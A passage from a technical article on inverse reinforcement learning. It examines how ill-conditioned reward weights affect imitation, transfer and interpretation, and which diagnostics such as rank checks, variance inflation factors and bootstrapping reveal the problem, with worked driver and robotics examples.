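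These losses count entropy as well as reward, which suits a driver who values variety or chooses with some randomness. Counting reward alone can change the ranking. In the uncorrelated city, the estimate (1.5, 0) earns a reward of 1.5, compared with 1.25 for the true weights, because larger weights make the planner's choices less random. For a planner that takes the best of a fixed number of routes, only the direction of the weight vector matters. Such a planner would lose 11% of the available gain with (1.5, 0) and 20% with the equally plausible (0.5, 1.0).

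The quadratic formula can be inaccurate for very large errors. The underpass that floods had a true penalty of 4.6, but an optimiser given a sample without exceptions returned 13.8. If the alternative is an equally good route, the formula with curvature taken at the true penalty gives a loss of 0.42. The actual loss is 0.010, because both penalties lead to almost complete avoidance. But if the only alternative in another city were a detour with a penalty of 9 units, the driver would use the underpass 98.8% of the time, while a planner with the inflated penalty would avoid it 99.2% of the time and lose about 4.3 units per trip.

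### Copying behaviour in the same environment

For imitation, $H'$ equals $H$ and the expected loss reduces to $\beta d/(2n)$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the same value for large samples. The loss does not depend on the correlation between features, because collinearity enlarges the errors along the weak direction but makes behaviour less sensitive to them by the same factor. An analyst who wants to predict next month's trips in the same city therefore need not worry about a condition number of 99.

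Random transitions in the source raise the loss. In the drawbridge case with one unknown weight, they raise the maximum-entropy fit's expected loss after 100 trips from 0.005 to 0.020.

Inaccurate weights also matter little when the copied behaviour is scored with other weights on the same features. The fitted policy reproduces the demonstrated feature averages, so its return under any such weights differs from the demonstrator's only because of sampling noise in $\hat\phi$.

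However, "the same environment" has to include the same mix of starting points. Suppose a taxi company fits a model on trips from the suburbs, where the fastest route is usually the shortest, and uses it for trips across the centre, where it often isn't. $H'$ is then different even though the road network is the same.

### Carrying the reward to a new environment

When a learned reward is transferred to a new environment, the loss depends on how much that environment separates features that were correlated in the old one. Early theoretical work examined when demonstrations determine the reward well enough for exact transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that transfer to arbitrary new transition laws and constraints requires identifying the reward up to an additive constant. Transfer to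 a single known environment can require less. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which observing experts in two environments is enough to act optimally in a third, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

Rolland and colleagues state their conditions in terms of the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. A rank condition either holds or fails, and they warn that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a condition can be badly misleading when the fit is only approximate. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy loses at most ε under the true reward in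 each environment.

Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 per step in the second state. The analyst observes one expert in each of two environments. In the first environment, the actions don't affect the next state, and in the second they affect it only slightly. Both experts therefore act almost at random, and the exact opposite of the true reward explains their behavior nearly as well as the true reward does. The rank condition holds, so knowing both policies exactly would determine the reward up to a constant. Yet in a third environment, where actions matter more, planning with the reversed reward loses about 4.81.

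Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with a measure of the angle between two subspaces. Each environment has a subspace of reward changes that leave its optimal policy unchanged. A good fit in one environment confines the learned reward to a thin slab around the true reward, parallel to that subspace. Good fits in two environments confine it to the overlap of two slabs. The overlap is compact if the slabs cross at a wide angle. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin, and the learned reward may be far from the true one.

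Principal angles extend the ordinary angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. The smallest of them is always zero here, because adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour in either environment. The second one, $\psi$, controls the error. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\psi/2)},$$

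where $c$ depends on the decision problem. When the angle is small, halving it quadruples the bound. A zero angle corresponds to an unidentifiable reward and a small one to an ill-conditioned reward.

The bound's form is more useful than its numerical values, because with entropy regularisation $1/c$ grows exponentially with the effective horizon and with the inverse of the temperature. For a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a temperature of 1, one factor alone is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and that their conditions are sufficient, not necessary. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments where the *largest* principal angle from the source is small.

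Their experiments support the role of the angle. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and the wind strength set the angle between the environments. When these winds were stronger, the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions. Neither the experiments nor the theorems use the structure of a linear reward with a few features. For such a reward, one can compare $H$ and $H'$ directly.

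Villin and colleagues make this comparison by finding the direction in which the new environment's curvature is largest relative to the information already gathered. In the running example, that direction is (1, −1), where the uncorrelated city has 50 times the curvature of the source city. Their bound on the transfer loss multiplies this ratio, adjusted for the number of demonstrations, by the squared size of the confidence region. They add a second term for directions that no source environment covers, and more demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce that term.

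Villin and colleagues also found that a learned reward may transfer no better than copied behaviour. They collected 100 demonstrations in one environment drawn from a varied set, then tested the learned reward and a policy cloned from the demonstrator on 1,000 unseen environments. The worst-case loss averaged 0.24 for the learned reward and 0.20 for the cloned policy. Their features were indicators of individual states and actions, so some of the loss probably comes from unidentifiable directions and some from weak ones. As a remedy, they study how to choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates.

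The usual procedure estimates the reward in the source environment and then solves the new environment as if that estimate were exact. Any error left in the source equations shifts the estimated action values in the new environment in proportion to its size. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead solve the equations for both environments jointly, which cancels this first-order effect. They prove bounds on the resulting policy's loss, and their tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the theoretical comparison.

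The joint method cannot make up for information missing from the demonstrations. Its guarantees require source data that cover the states and actions the new policy would reach, and the bounds grow as this coverage decreases. The main analysis also assumes the expert's policy is known, so it omits the sampling error that produced the 0.25 in the running example.

### Reading the weights as a statement of values

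Sometimes nobody plans to act on the weights. An economist may want to know what a driver would pay to save an hour, or an auditor which of two aims an agent puts first. No matrix $H'$ then discounts the errors. What counts is the standard error of the particular weight, or combination of weights, that answers the question. For a combination $c\cdot\theta$ in a deterministic source, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,c^\top H^{-1}c}{n}}.$$

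The driver's relative concern for distance is the second weight divided by the first, and its true value is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.98, the two plausible wrong estimates, (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.0), give ratios of 0 and 2, so a published "value of distance" from this data set would be close to meaningless. The analyst could still report the sum of the weights with some confidence. Accurate predictions in the same city are not evidence that the separate weights are correct.

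Forecasting the effect of a policy lies between transfer and description. Rolland and colleagues point out that economists need investors' preferences to assess a tax on financial transactions, because records of how investors trade today are not enough. If the economist is assessing one specific tax, the loss formula applies, with $H'$ taken from the market under that tax. If the estimated preferences will be used for policies nobody has proposed yet, the economist should look at the full covariance of the weights.

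### Comparing people or groups

The difference between two people's estimated weights contains the errors in both estimates, so its covariance matrix is the sum of the two individual covariance matrices. Suppose two drivers have identical weights and the analyst has 100 trips from each, with a correlation of 0.98 between the features. The difference between their estimated weights on time has a standard error of 0.71. The estimates differ by more than 0.5, half the true weight, in about 48% of such pairs.

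Averaging over many people reduces this noise. With 50 drivers in each of two groups, the difference between the group means has a standard error of 0.10. But noise still inflates the spread of the individual estimates. If everyone in two cities has the same preferences, the estimated weights on time have a standard deviation of 0.10 in a city with uncorrelated features and 0.50 in one with a correlation of 0.98. An analyst who ignored the difference in $H$ might conclude that people in the second city have more varied tastes.

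Differences in consistency also cause a problem, because choices reveal only $\theta/\beta$, the weights divided by the temperature. A driver with weights (1, 0.5) and a temperature of 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as one with weights (2, 1) and a temperature of 1. A group that chooses more consistently will therefore seem to care more about every feature. Taking ratios of weights removes the unknown scale, but a ratio of two poorly separated weights is unstable, as the range from 0 to 2 showed.

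### Planning against every plausible set of weights

If no more evidence is available, a planner can account for the whole range of plausible weights. Lazzati and Metelli choose the output whose worst loss over all plausible rewards is smallest. In their illustration, Alice values three kinds of object along a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A learner must estimate from six pieces of feedback how strongly she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but the rewards consistent with the feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary consistent reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so even the robust answer does not show which policy Alice prefers.

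In the driver example, this rule leads to the same policy as using the estimate alone. Suppose the plausible weights form a 95% confidence ellipse from 100 trips at a correlation of 0.98, and the estimate at its centre happens to equal the true weights, (1, 0.5). Because the ellipse is symmetric, the policy with the smallest worst-case loss in the uncorrelated city is the one for the centre. The calculation also shows the planner that the loss could be as high as 1.5.

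A more cautious planner maximises the lowest *value* over the ellipse, with value measured relative to random choice. This is equivalent to acting on the plausible weights closest to zero, about (0.64, 0.62). It raises the guaranteed value from just below zero to 0.40. If the original estimate was correct, the planner loses 0.07 of a possible 0.63.

The cautious planner loses little reward here because this driver's two weights are fairly similar. It loses more with a driver who likes long routes and has weights of (2, −0.5). Even when the estimate is again exactly right, the planner acts on (0.84, 0.55), so it favors shorter routes against the driver's preference and gives up 1.22 out of a possible 2.13.

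Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that worst-case planning can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. They propose minimising the average loss over a bounded set of plausible rewards, which they show is the same as planning with the set's average reward, or centroid. They also found that weighting every reward in a cube equally favours some policies before any demonstration arrives, and they construct sets without that bias. Their method addresses ambiguity that remains even when the expert's policy is known exactly. For the driver's symmetric ellipse, the centroid is the original estimate, so averaging would leave the expected loss in the uncorrelated city at 0.25.

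## How to check whether the weights can be trusted

An optimiser that reports convergence has found a minimum of the loss, but the weights may still be arbitrary. In EconIRL's *Abstract MDP 2*, a set of simulations published with a Python package for inverse reinforcement learning, the third of three features was exactly twice the second. Four estimators each fitted 20 data sets of 40,000 choices. Three of them reported convergence every time, and all four reproduced the true choice probabilities to within about 0.3 percentage points. Two of the weights were nevertheless unidentifiable, which could be detected from the feature matrix because its rank was 2 instead of 3 and its condition number was about $3\times10^{16}$.

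### Before fitting

The first step is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that the choice of units does not affect the condition number. It is best to calculate the standard deviation among routes with the same starting point, because differences in trip length would otherwise dominate it.

The next step is to compute the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The matrix should contain the differences in features between actions, since a choice depends on how the options compare. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses these differences to count the reward directions that one player's responses to another can distinguish. EconIRL has a diagnostic function that computes the rank and condition number twice, first for a matrix of the features of all state–action pairs, and then after subtracting the last action's features in each state from those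 of the other actions.

The feature matrix can have a much higher rank than the matrix of differences between actions. In EconIRL's *Gridworld navigation*, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. The reward has three features: a penalty for each step outside the goal, a bonus for reaching it, and the current distance from it. The feature matrix has rank 3 and, according to EconIRL, a modest condition number of 7.45. But the penalty and the distance depend only on the current cell, so they are the same for all five actions there. Subtracting one action's features from another's leaves zeros in both columns, and the rank falls to 1.

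The condition number of the differences is meaningful only alongside this rank, because the EconIRL function discards singular values below $10^{-12}$ before dividing the largest by the smallest. In the gridworld, only one singular value remains, so the ratio is 1, the best possible value, even though two of the three columns are empty.

A low rank can also wrongly suggest that the weights can't be trusted. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* explains that a feature shared by all actions can still affect choices if the actions lead to different future states. For the commuter, the minutes spent on the current road segment are the same whichever way the car turns next, but the turn determines which segments follow. The gridworld page instead concludes that the penalty and the distance cancel out of every choice probability.

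The gridworld is such a case. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* characterises all the rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one. Each differs from the true reward by a function of the current state minus the discounted expected value of that function in the next state. Only one combination of changes to the gridworld's three weights has this form. It raises both the reward for each step outside the goal and the bonus at the goal, in a proportion that adds the same discounted total to every path. $H$ therefore has one zero eigenvalue, not two. The distance weight is identifiable, but its estimate probably has a large error because one step changes the distance feature by only 1/16.

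Full rank doesn't guarantee that the weights can be trusted either. For example, a feature that is 1 on entering the old town and −1 on leaving it passes the rank check because it differs between actions, but its weight can't be determined from trips that start and end outside the old town. EconIRL proves that full rank is enough to determine the weights once the reward differences between actions are known. Recovering those differences from behaviour usually requires fixing the reward of one reference action in each state.

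A more reliable check is to compute $H$ from the feature advantages, using zero or any other plausible weights. Even a poor guess gives the correct rank, because the directions with zero curvature are the same for all weights. The sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues change with the guess, so they are only preliminary.

A rank check cannot detect ill-conditioning. EconIRL's maximum-entropy estimator warns when the feature differences have too low a rank, but two features with a correlation of 0.98 still have full rank and trigger no warning. A feature matrix also doesn't show where the demonstrator went, because it counts every state equally. EconIRL's *Pre-Estimation Checks* therefore adds the share of states that the demonstrations cover and the probability of the rarest action. Its example of a healthy data set has eight features with rank 8 and a condition number of 1.373. The demonstrations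 cover all 25 states, and every action the agents take has a probability of at least 0.13.

### Curvature and standard errors after the fit

The analyst can calculate $H$ at the fitted weights and read the weak directions from its eigenvectors. Software often does not do this. Stata, a statistics package, checks that the Hessian has full rank at the solution, but according to its manual, the test does not show which parameters are unidentified. The test also works only if the optimiser reaches a candidate maximum. If the fit included a ridge penalty, $H$ should be calculated without it, because the penalty adds curvature that did not come from the demonstrations.

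Standard errors for single weights can mislead because they leave out the correlation between the errors in those weights. In the city with many routes, with 100 trips and a correlation of 0.98 between time and distance, both weights have a standard error of 0.50. If the estimates equaled the true weights, 1 for time and 0.5 for distance, the weight on time would be two standard errors from zero and the weight on distance only one. An analyst who tested them separately might conclude that the driver hardly cares about either. But the two errors have a correlation of −0.98, so the sum of the weights would be 15 standard errors from zero.

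### Inflation factors and condition indices

Regression analysts have standard measures of collinearity, and these can be applied to $H$. The variance inflation factor is the variance of an estimated weight divided by the variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated, as *Overcoming the inconsistences of the variance inflation factor* (2020) defines it. For weight $j$ this is

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j=H_{jj}\,(H^{-1})_{jj},$$

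which does not depend on the features' units. With two features of correlation $\rho$ it equals $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.98 it is 25, so the standard error is five times what it would be without the correlation.

Belsley, Kuh and Welsch introduced condition indices as a regression diagnostic. Each index is the largest singular value of the scaled data matrix divided by one of that matrix's singular values. The eigenvalues of $H$ are proportional to the squares of the corresponding singular values, so the largest index is the square root of $H$'s condition number. In the running example it is $\sqrt{99}$, or about 10.

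The customary threshold for the inflation factor is 10, so a value of 25 signals a serious problem. The documentation of the R package *multiColl* (2019) follows Belsley in treating condition indices between 20 and 30 as moderate and those above 30 as problematic, so an index of 10 signals none. The verdicts conflict because the inflation factor measures variance and the index is closer to a standard error. For two features, if $\kappa$ is the largest index, the standard error grows by a factor of

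$$\sqrt{\mathrm{VIF}}=\tfrac12\left(\kappa+\frac1\kappa\right).$$

This puts the common thresholds on one scale:

| Threshold | Correlation between two features | Growth in the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation factor of 10 | 0.949 | 3.2 times |
| Condition index of 10 | 0.980 | 5.1 times |
| Condition index of 30 | 0.998 | 15 times |
| Condition index of 100 | 0.9998 | 50 times |

An analyst who forgot the square root and compared 99 with the threshold of 30 would reach the opposite conclusion. Published practice offers little guidance on which threshold to use. *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (2026) reviewed 100 studies that reported a condition number or a similar measure, and 61% stated no threshold. Others used 10 or 30, and some used 30 for collinearity and 100 for severe collinearity. The review calls the choice largely arbitrary. EconIRL's *Pre-Estimation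 Checks* for an adversarial method says training may slow down above about 100, which is a separate issue from the precision of the weights.

None of these thresholds accounts for the number of demonstrations. With 10,000 trips, the standard error in the running example falls to 0.05, but the inflation factor is still 25. *Overcoming the inconsistences of the variance inflation factor* makes the same point about regression, where a factor above 10 need not mean a large variance if the sample is large. The factor measures only how much the correlation reduces precision, so the standard error is needed to tell how precise the weights are.

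Both measures can also miss a feature that barely varies. The toll has a standard deviation of 0.1 euros and no correlation with time, so its inflation factor and its condition index after rescaling are both 1. *multiColl* handles this problem in regression by including the intercept, a column of ones, and leaving the other columns uncentred. This would give an index of 60 if the average toll were 3 euros and 600 if it were 30 euros, although the driver's choices would be equally informative in both cases, because adding the same toll to every route does not affect them. For reward weights, it is better to compare the weight with its standard error. The toll's weight is 0.5, and its standard error is 1.0.

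Belsley, Kuh and Welsch also divide the variance of each weight among the singular values. These variance proportions show which weights a weak direction affects. In the running example, the direction (1, −1) accounts for 99% of the variance of each weight. If the analyst added a third feature uncorrelated with the other two, this direction would account for none of the variance of the third weight, so the analyst could rely on that weight while distrusting the others.

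### Resampling whole trajectories

The standard error formula assumes that the loss is close to quadratic over the range of plausible weights. A bootstrap relaxes this assumption. The analyst randomly draws 100 trips with replacement from the 100 observed trips, refits the weights, and repeats this many times. The spread of the refitted weights approximates the sampling error of the original estimate. With 100 resamples, the default for EconIRL's maximum-entropy estimator, the bootstrap standard error itself has an error of about 7%.

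The analyst must resample whole trips, because the choices within a trip depend on one another. If the data come from many drivers whose habits persist from trip to trip, the analyst should resample drivers instead. EconIRL's *Post-Estimation Diagnostics* offers this option, along with standard errors that allow for dependence among each person's choices.

The usual formula for standard errors fails when the likelihood falls so slowly along the weak direction that its curvature changes before it has fallen much. Ill-conditioning alone does not make the formula fail. In the running example it is exact at a condition number of 99, and a bootstrap would give nearly the same answer. The software developers netify-dev give a broader rule, recommending a bootstrap when the Hessian is ill-conditioned because the usual standard errors become unreliable.

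The bootstrap can also give a standard error of zero for a weight whose estimate is infinite. This happens if none of the 100 trips uses the underpass that floods. No resample will use it either, so every refit diverges and stops at the same arbitrary penalty, 13.8 with the tolerance used earlier. If one trip does use the underpass, about 37% of the resamples will omit it, and their refits will diverge. An analyst should count the refits that fail or return extreme weights before averaging the results.

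### Plotting the likelihood along the weak direction

A plot of the log-likelihood along the weakest eigenvector shows problems that a single standard error cannot. The analyst moves the weights a distance $t$ from the estimate in that direction and records how far the log-likelihood falls. If the log-likelihood is not quadratic, the analyst should refit the other combinations of weights at each point. A fall of 1.92 marks the ends of an approximate 95% interval.

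In the running example, the fall is $t^2$ along (1, −1), so the interval extends 1.39 in each direction, and each weight has changed by 0.98 at either end. Along (1, 1), the same fall occurs after each weight has changed by only 0.10 in either direction. For the underpass without exceptions, the curve would level off without a peak, which shows that the estimate is infinite.

When transitions are random, this interval is too narrow for the maximum-entropy fit, because it leaves out the noise from chance events such as the drawbridge. A bootstrap of whole trips would include that noise.

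### Refitting data from known weights

Real demonstrations do not come with the true reward, so EconIRL's *Simulation Study* generates demonstrations from known weights and fits them as if the weights were unknown. An analyst can do the same with the environment and sample size of the real study, generating demonstrations first from the fitted weights and then from weights further along the weak direction, such as (1.5, 0) in the running example. If the two sets of estimates overlap heavily, the analyst cannot use the real sample to tell those weights apart either.

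*Abstract MDP 2* reports a test of this kind with 300 states and two actions. One action always had zero reward, and the other had the features $1$, $x$ and $x^2+1$, where $x$ is the state's position on a scale from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten data sets of 30,000 choices each, maximum-likelihood estimates of the three weights had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.13, close to the true value of the third weight, 0.13. For each weight, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in nine of the ten data sets, but that is too few data sets to measure coverage precisely.

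Other estimators revealed problems that a single fit would have hidden. One gave good estimates but finite standard errors in only one data set of the ten. Another, called SEES, approximates the value function with smooth curves. Its intervals contained the true weights only 20% to 40% of the time, even though its choice probabilities were within about 2 percentage points of the true ones. On average it overestimated the first two weights by 0.44 and underestimated the third by 0.44. Errors in those proportions change the reward in proportion to

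$$1+x-(x^2+1)=x-x^2,$$

which never exceeds 0.25. SEES's approximation error had moved the estimate along a weak direction.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

The checks so far assume that the analyst has the right features and the right description of how the demonstrator chooses. If either is wrong, all the checks can still give reassuring results.

Suppose the driver in the running example also likes to avoid traffic lights, which the analyst has left out. Measured in standard deviations, the number of lights avoided has a weight of 0.2, a correlation of 0.1 with time saved and no correlation with distance saved. The demonstrated averages then move by only 0.02 in time, but the estimate moves by

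$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.02\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

With unlimited data the fitted weights converge to about (1.5, 0), so the driver seems not to care about distance. If time and distance were uncorrelated, the same omission would change the weight on time by 0.02. A weak direction magnifies both sampling noise and errors in the model, and more data reduce only the noise.

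With 10,000 trips, the standard errors would be 0.05 and the bootstrap would agree with them. Simulations from the fitted weights would recover those weights. The fitted model would match the joint distribution of time and distance savings exactly, so no test on these two features could reveal the mistake. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) notes that a model can fit the distribution of the data and still misdescribe how the data relate to the quantity of interest.

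It also recommends standard errors that remain valid under misspecification. The covariance formula $H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}/n$ provides them if $\Sigma$ is computed from the observed trips. These standard errors measure uncertainty around the value the estimator converges to, here (1.5, 0). EconIRL's account of feature rank describes that value as a projection, the best approximation to the reward that the chosen features allow, and the accuracy of that approximation depends on which situations are most common in the data.

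Data outside the fitted features can expose the problem. An analyst with a record of traffic lights can check the fitted model's prediction that the driver's routes avoid 0.15 standard deviations more lights than average, when the true figure is 0.30. The gap is 1.5 standard errors with 100 trips, but almost five with 1,000. Trips in another city would also help if the features have different correlations there, because the omission would shift the weights by a different amount and the two estimates would disagree. The analyst can also simulate a demonstrator with a plausible fault, such as a strong preference for familiar roads, and fit the usual model to see how sensitive the weights are to that fault.

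### Judging a trajectory while it unfolds

In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) developed a test of whether the observations made so far during a movement are enough to determine the weights, which can be useful in robotics. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a weighted sum of cost features in a system with known, deterministic dynamics, and that its movements are optimal or nearly so.

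If a trajectory is optimal, a very small change in any control input leaves the total cost unchanged to first order. Such a change affects the cost immediately and through later states. Within the observed segment, both effects can be calculated up to the unknown weights. The effect beyond the segment depends on how sensitive the future cost is to the last observed state, which adds one unknown number for each dimension of the state. Every time step therefore gives as many linear equations as there are control inputs. Jin and colleagues collect their coefficients in the recovery matrix $M$:

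$$M\begin{pmatrix}\omega\\ \lambda\end{pmatrix}=0,$$

where $\omega$ contains the $r$ feature weights and $\lambda$ the $n$ unknown sensitivities. (In this subsection, $n$ is the number of state dimensions and $\lambda$ is not a penalty.)

If the rank of $M$ reaches $r+n-1$, all solutions lie on a single line, so the weights are determined up to scale. Each new observation adds rows to $M$, and Jin and colleagues derive an update that avoids recomputing the rest. Under a mild condition on the dynamics, more data never reduce the rank. With $m$ control inputs, the segment needs at least $(r+n-1)/m$ steps to reach this rank.

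Noise gives the matrix full rank even when the features are correct, so in practice the test divides the second-smallest singular value by the smallest and stops when the ratio exceeds a threshold. A large ratio means that one solution fits the equations much better than any independent alternative.

Jin and colleagues simulated a robot arm with two joints, whose costs were the squared torques at each joint. Based on the number of equations, recovering the weights takes at least three time steps. With a threshold of 100, the algorithm used an average of 65 of the 2,000 steps at the lowest noise level and 289 at the highest. The relative error of the weights was 0.0018 at the lowest noise level and 0.0010 at the highest, because the algorithm offset the noise by using more steps. Adding four irrelevant features at the middle noise level increased the average number of steps used from 101 to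 414.

The ratio can be low because the segment is too short or too noisy, because two features are nearly collinear, or because a relevant feature is missing. Nearly collinear features give $M$ a second small singular value. If a relevant feature is missing, no set of weights satisfies the equations, and the smallest singular value stays large. Observing more of the movement can help in the first two cases, but it does not make up for a missing feature.

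In *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances*, Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar (2020) use a similar measure to decide which data to keep. While learning the demonstrator's dynamics, their method replaces a stored data point with a new one if this raises the smallest singular value of the stored data by a set proportion. The convergence speed they guarantee increases with this singular value.

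### What to report

Software usually prints one line per weight. The summary from EconIRL's maximum-entropy estimator, for example, lists each estimate with its standard error and 95% interval but omits the covariances. If the estimate in the running example is (1, 0.5), the separate intervals run from 0.02 to 1.98 and from −0.48 to 1.48. Each weight in (1.5, 1.0) falls within its interval, even though the data decisively rule out the pair.

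A confidence ellipsoid avoids this mistake. With $C=H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}$, it contains all weights that satisfy

$$n\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top C^{-1}(\theta-\hat\theta)\le q,$$

where $q$ is 5.99 for a 95% region with two weights. In the running example the ellipse extends 0.17 from its centre along (1, 1) and 1.73 along (1, −1). In words, the sum of the weights is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.10, and their difference is 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0. The report should state both, so that readers do not mistake an undetermined difference for evidence that the driver values the two features equally.

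The ellipsoid is an approximation. Villin and colleagues prove that such a region contains the true weights only after the data provide a minimum amount of information about every identifiable direction. Their proven minimum is conservative and grows with the fourth power of the trip length, so refitting simulated data is a more practical way to check the region's coverage.

A study with a particular question should report an interval for the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives intervals for the learned reward instead of for individual parameters, although its theory assumes a well-conditioned information matrix. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows how to estimate the difference in value between two policies without identifying the reward,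 by replacing the reward with the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. This works because the unidentifiable part of the reward adds the same amount to every policy's discounted total, so it cancels in the difference. It no longer cancels if the transitions change, so the method does not work for comparing policies in a new environment.

Readers need the full covariance matrix, the number of independent trajectories, the assumed temperature and the units of each feature. With these, they can calculate the standard error of any combination of weights, or the expected loss in an environment the original analyst did not consider.

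## Experiments in control, walking, driving and maintenance decisions

Studies of people usually evaluate the estimated weights by how well they predict behaviour, because the true weights are unknown. Two simulations, one of a control system and one of walking, show that this can be a weak test.

### Steering a linear system

A linear-quadratic regulator is a common type of automatic controller. It controls a system whose state vector $x_t$ changes according to $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the control input. Its inputs minimise the total of $x_t^\top Qx_t+\|u_t\|^2$ over time. The entries of the cost matrix $Q$ are weights on the squares and products of the state variables, so a system with three state variables has six weights. The best input has the form $u_t=K_tx_t$, where $K_t$ is called the gain.

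In *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents*, Zhang and Ringh (2021) tried to recover $Q$ from snapshots of many identical agents, such as fish in a school, without knowing which agent moved where. They proved that exact snapshots determine $Q$ uniquely if the inputs can steer the system to any state and the snapshots cover more moments than there are state variables. The true $Q$ is also the only solution of a convex optimisation problem, so in theory a solver should find it.

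Zhang and Ringh generated 500 random systems with three state variables and one input, and observed 15 agents at 20 moments without noise. The solver sometimes returned a matrix far from the true $Q$. The objective was so flat around its minimum that the difference between its values at the solver's answer and at the true $Q$ was several orders of magnitude smaller than the objective itself. The estimated gains, which are enough to predict the agents' movements, were generally more accurate than the estimated $Q$.

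Zhang and Ringh attribute the problem to the controllability matrix, which for three state variables has the columns $B$, $AB$ and $A^2B$. These show how an input affects the state one, two and three steps later. If a change in $Q$ almost disappears when multiplied by this matrix, it hardly affects behaviour. The condition number of the matrix ranged from about 290 to 740,000 across the 500 systems. Fast sampling probably explains part of this. The systems took a step every 0.05 seconds, which is short enough that $A$ is close to the identity matrix and the three columns are nearly parallel. With three columns, the condition number grows roughly as the inverse square of the time step, which here is $1/0.05^2=400$.

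A simplified heater shows how a weight can have almost no effect on the gain. Suppose the heater changes the air temperature directly, and at each step the wall's deviation from its target changes by 1% of the air's deviation. The controllability matrix has a condition number of 200. The controller makes two decisions, with a weight of 1 on each squared deviation. At the first decision, it reduces the heating by 0.600 units for each degree the air is too warm, but by only 0.004 units for each degree the wall is too warm. Doubling the weight on the wall raises the response to the wall to 0.008 and leaves the response to the air at 0.600.

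An observer who mistook one weight for the other would still predict this heater almost perfectly. But in a building where the wall's deviation changed as much as the air's, the two weights would give responses to the wall of 0.29 and 0.44.

The solver's limited precision was enough to move the estimate, so the experiment shows ill-conditioning without sampling noise. Zhang and Ringh used noisy observations of a system that was not ill-conditioned to show that the error shrinks as the number of agents grows. In another test with 200 noisy data sets, they gave the method a noise covariance 10% or 20% larger than the true one, and the estimates were slightly better than with the correct value. They suspect that the noise and the numerical difficulty together caused this.

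### A simulated walker

In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019) simulated a two-dimensional walking figure with a torso, two thighs and two shanks. The cost function had three features: squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the squared rate at which the torques change. They computed the optimal step for four sets of weights. One set weighted the features equally, and each of the others penalised one feature more heavily. They then tried to recover each set of weights from its single optimal step.

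The method searches for weights under which the demonstrated step has a lower cost than every step in a set of alternatives. It then computes the best step under those weights, adds it to the set and repeats, for up to 25 rounds. It returns the weights whose best step came closest to the demonstration.

With the correct model and features, the average error in the weights was below 1% at both the original speed and a faster one. The three features are easy to separate because the walker can reduce one by increasing another. When Rebula and colleagues penalised hip torque more heavily, the hip cost fell from 0.098 to 0.036 and the knee cost rose from 0.081 to 0.204.

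They then introduced four kinds of error, one at a time. They added 5% noise to the observed movement, made the model's legs 10% too heavy, set its speed 10% too high, or included three irrelevant features in the fit: torso angle, step length and foot height.

Of these four conditions, noise produced the largest trajectory error but the smallest weight error. No physically possible step could reproduce the random jitter in the data, so the fitted step had to differ from the observed one. The method begins by finding physically possible steps near the observed one, which probably smooths out much of the noise.

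With irrelevant features, by contrast, the weights were the least accurate of any condition, but the trajectory error was an order of magnitude smaller than in the other three. The large weight errors arose when the true weights were equal. The search tested weights close to the true ones but selected others that put substantial weight on irrelevant features, because those weights produced a step that matched the demonstration slightly better.

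A combination of the irrelevant features could evidently stand in for the real costs. In a simpler example from Rebula and colleagues, squared torque and cubed torque are so strongly correlated that a single trial may not separate them. They did not calculate the curvature along the confusing combination, so a single step may determine that direction only weakly or not at all. They also used only one demonstration in each condition, so their results don't show how much the weights would vary between noisy recordings.

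Fitting with the wrong leg mass or the wrong speed tests the behaviour model instead. The fit still identified the most heavily penalised feature in both cases. But Rebula and colleagues warn that a constraint missing from the model can look like a preference. If an analyst forgets that a treadmill sets the walker's speed, for instance, they may infer from the fit that the walker prefers that speed.

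### Drivers on a highway

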